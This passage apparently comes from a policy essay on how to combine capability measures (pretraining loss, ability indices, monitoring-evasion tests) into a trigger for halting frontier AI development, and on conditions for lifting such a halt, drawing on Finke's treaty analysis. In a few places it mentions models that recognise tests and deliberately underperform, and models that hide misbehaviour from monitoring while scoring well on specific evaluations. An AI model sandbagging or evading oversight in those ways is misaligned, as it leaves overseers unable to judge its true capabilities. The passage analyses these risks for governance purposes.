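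Some policy researchers would make automated research the main trigger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that if slowing AI becomes necessary, governments should set a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed it would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This proposal is milder than a halt, and Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. They also want any intervention to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, which a cap on all large training runs would not do.

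### Any measure or all of them

To use several measures as a trigger, the parties have to decide how to combine them. They could halt when any one measure crosses its limit, or only when all do. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how much this choice matters. Suppose the parties set limits at a pretraining loss of 0.89 and a score of 145 on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Index | Halt if either crosses | Halt only if both cross |
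|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | Yes | Yes |

The strict rule catches both GPT-4.5 and o3, and the lenient rule lets both through.

Halting development when any one of several measures flags a model catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. Suppose three measures each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Only 0.8 per cent of dangerous models (0.2³) would escape all three, but 27 per cent of harmless models (1 − 0.9³) would set off a false alarm.

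| Rule | Dangerous models missed (of 200) | Harmless models stopped (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 40 | 80 |
| Any of the three | 2 | 217 |
| All three | 98 | 1 |
| At least two of the three | 21 | 22 |

Requiring two measures out of three misses fewer dangerous models and raises fewer false alarms than relying on one measure. Halting when any of the three crosses its threshold would miss almost no dangerous models, but each false alarm would stop every developer. Under that rule, testing five harmless models would carry a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring all three would almost eliminate false alarms but let nearly half the dangerous models through.

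These advantages shrink when the measures have the same errors. If all three always agreed, every rule would give the same result as one measure alone. Two indices built from similar benchmarks would nearly always agree, and a model that recognised tests and deliberately underperformed could distort the results of both an ability index and a test of evasion. Pretraining loss and training compute are less vulnerable to this, because testers measure the loss before reinforcement learning and count operations without asking the model to do anything. A weak proxy can therefore be worth adding to better measures if its errors have a different cause.

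Gaming is another reason not to require every measure to cross its threshold before a halt. A developer could avoid the halt by keeping just the most easily manipulated measure from crossing, and for pretraining loss this may take almost no effort. If any one crossing triggered a halt, the developer would have to manipulate all the measures. Developers would also be less tempted to respond to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning, since the ability index would register the gains.

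How to combine measures depends on whether they describe the same thing. Loss and an ability index both estimate how capable a model is, so a high reading on either is a reason for concern. Ability and evasion of monitoring describe different things, and the danger depends on both. A sensible rule might halt a developer only if ability was high and monitoring was also poor, which is close to OpenAI's idea that progress past each threshold should require sufficient safeguards. That rule would fail if the monitoring tests were wrong, so parties who distrusted the tests might add a higher limit on ability that applied however good the monitoring seemed.

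Parties could also use the measures in stages. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes pairing cheap tests with a "limit eval", the hardest test that could in principle be run for a dangerous ability. For example, testers could have a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. The cheap tests should be easy enough that failing them is strong evidence that the model would fail the limit eval.

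In the example, crossing any of the three measures could trigger such a test. If the test caught 90 per cent of the dangerous models it examined and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the harmless ones, the parties would miss 21 dangerous models and stop only 4 harmless ones. They would have to test about 415 of the 1,000 models, and developers could keep building during each test. The parties could suspend a model's further training until the result arrived, but this would cause many short interruptions.

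### What would let development resume?

The choice of trigger also affects how a halt can end. If the parties stop because a model has scored above an agreed limit, its score will not fall while they wait. They therefore can't use that score to decide when it is safe to continue, unless they agree to raise the limit.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps training compute should be relaxed or ended. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a *relaxation condition* and one for permanently ending the agreement a *termination condition*. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most instead covered what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty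 has achieved its aim.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, which he tentatively ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: the condition should be met only when the parties have adequately dealt with the risks.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a state that changes its mind should have a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
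4. Precedent: states trust arrangements that have worked before.

A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it isn't tied to the level of risk. Developers who expected no renewal could also spend the waiting period preparing to race. Approval by a council of experts might track risk better, but governments could disagree with the council about which dangers matter most or how cautious to be. Finke considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether a list of technical problems has been solved that would provide a foundation for safe development. One such problem might be proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs.

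Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition for lifting a halt whether or not the risk had fallen. Others might try to keep the agreement in force after AI had become safe. A trigger that combined ability with evasion of monitoring would provide a condition for ending the halt, because development could resume once the evasion score had fallen far enough. But a developer could train its model to do well on the particular tests, lowering the score without reducing the model's ability to hide misbehaviour elsewhere. Testers would need fresh evaluations before the parties lifted the halt, just as they would before starting one.

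Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify when development could safely continue. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in MIRI's agreement. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories could respond if an outsider began building one. Under this plan, states could agree to stop before agreeing on how to restart, but they would have to accept conditions that nobody has written yet. A government that disliked those conditions might withdraw.

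A compute cap is easier to lift gradually than a ban defined by ability, because the parties can raise the number in steps. But each step may increase effective computation by more than the cap rises, because efficiency may have improved while the cap was in place. Suppose a cap of 10^24 operations lasted two years while efficiency tripled each year, and the parties then raised it tenfold. A run at the new cap would have 90 times the effective computation of a run at the old cap when the halt began. The increase would be larger still if some of the new methods worked best at large scale, as in Davidson's example. To limit the increase in effective computation to tenfold, the parties could raise the cap only to about 1.1 × 10^24.
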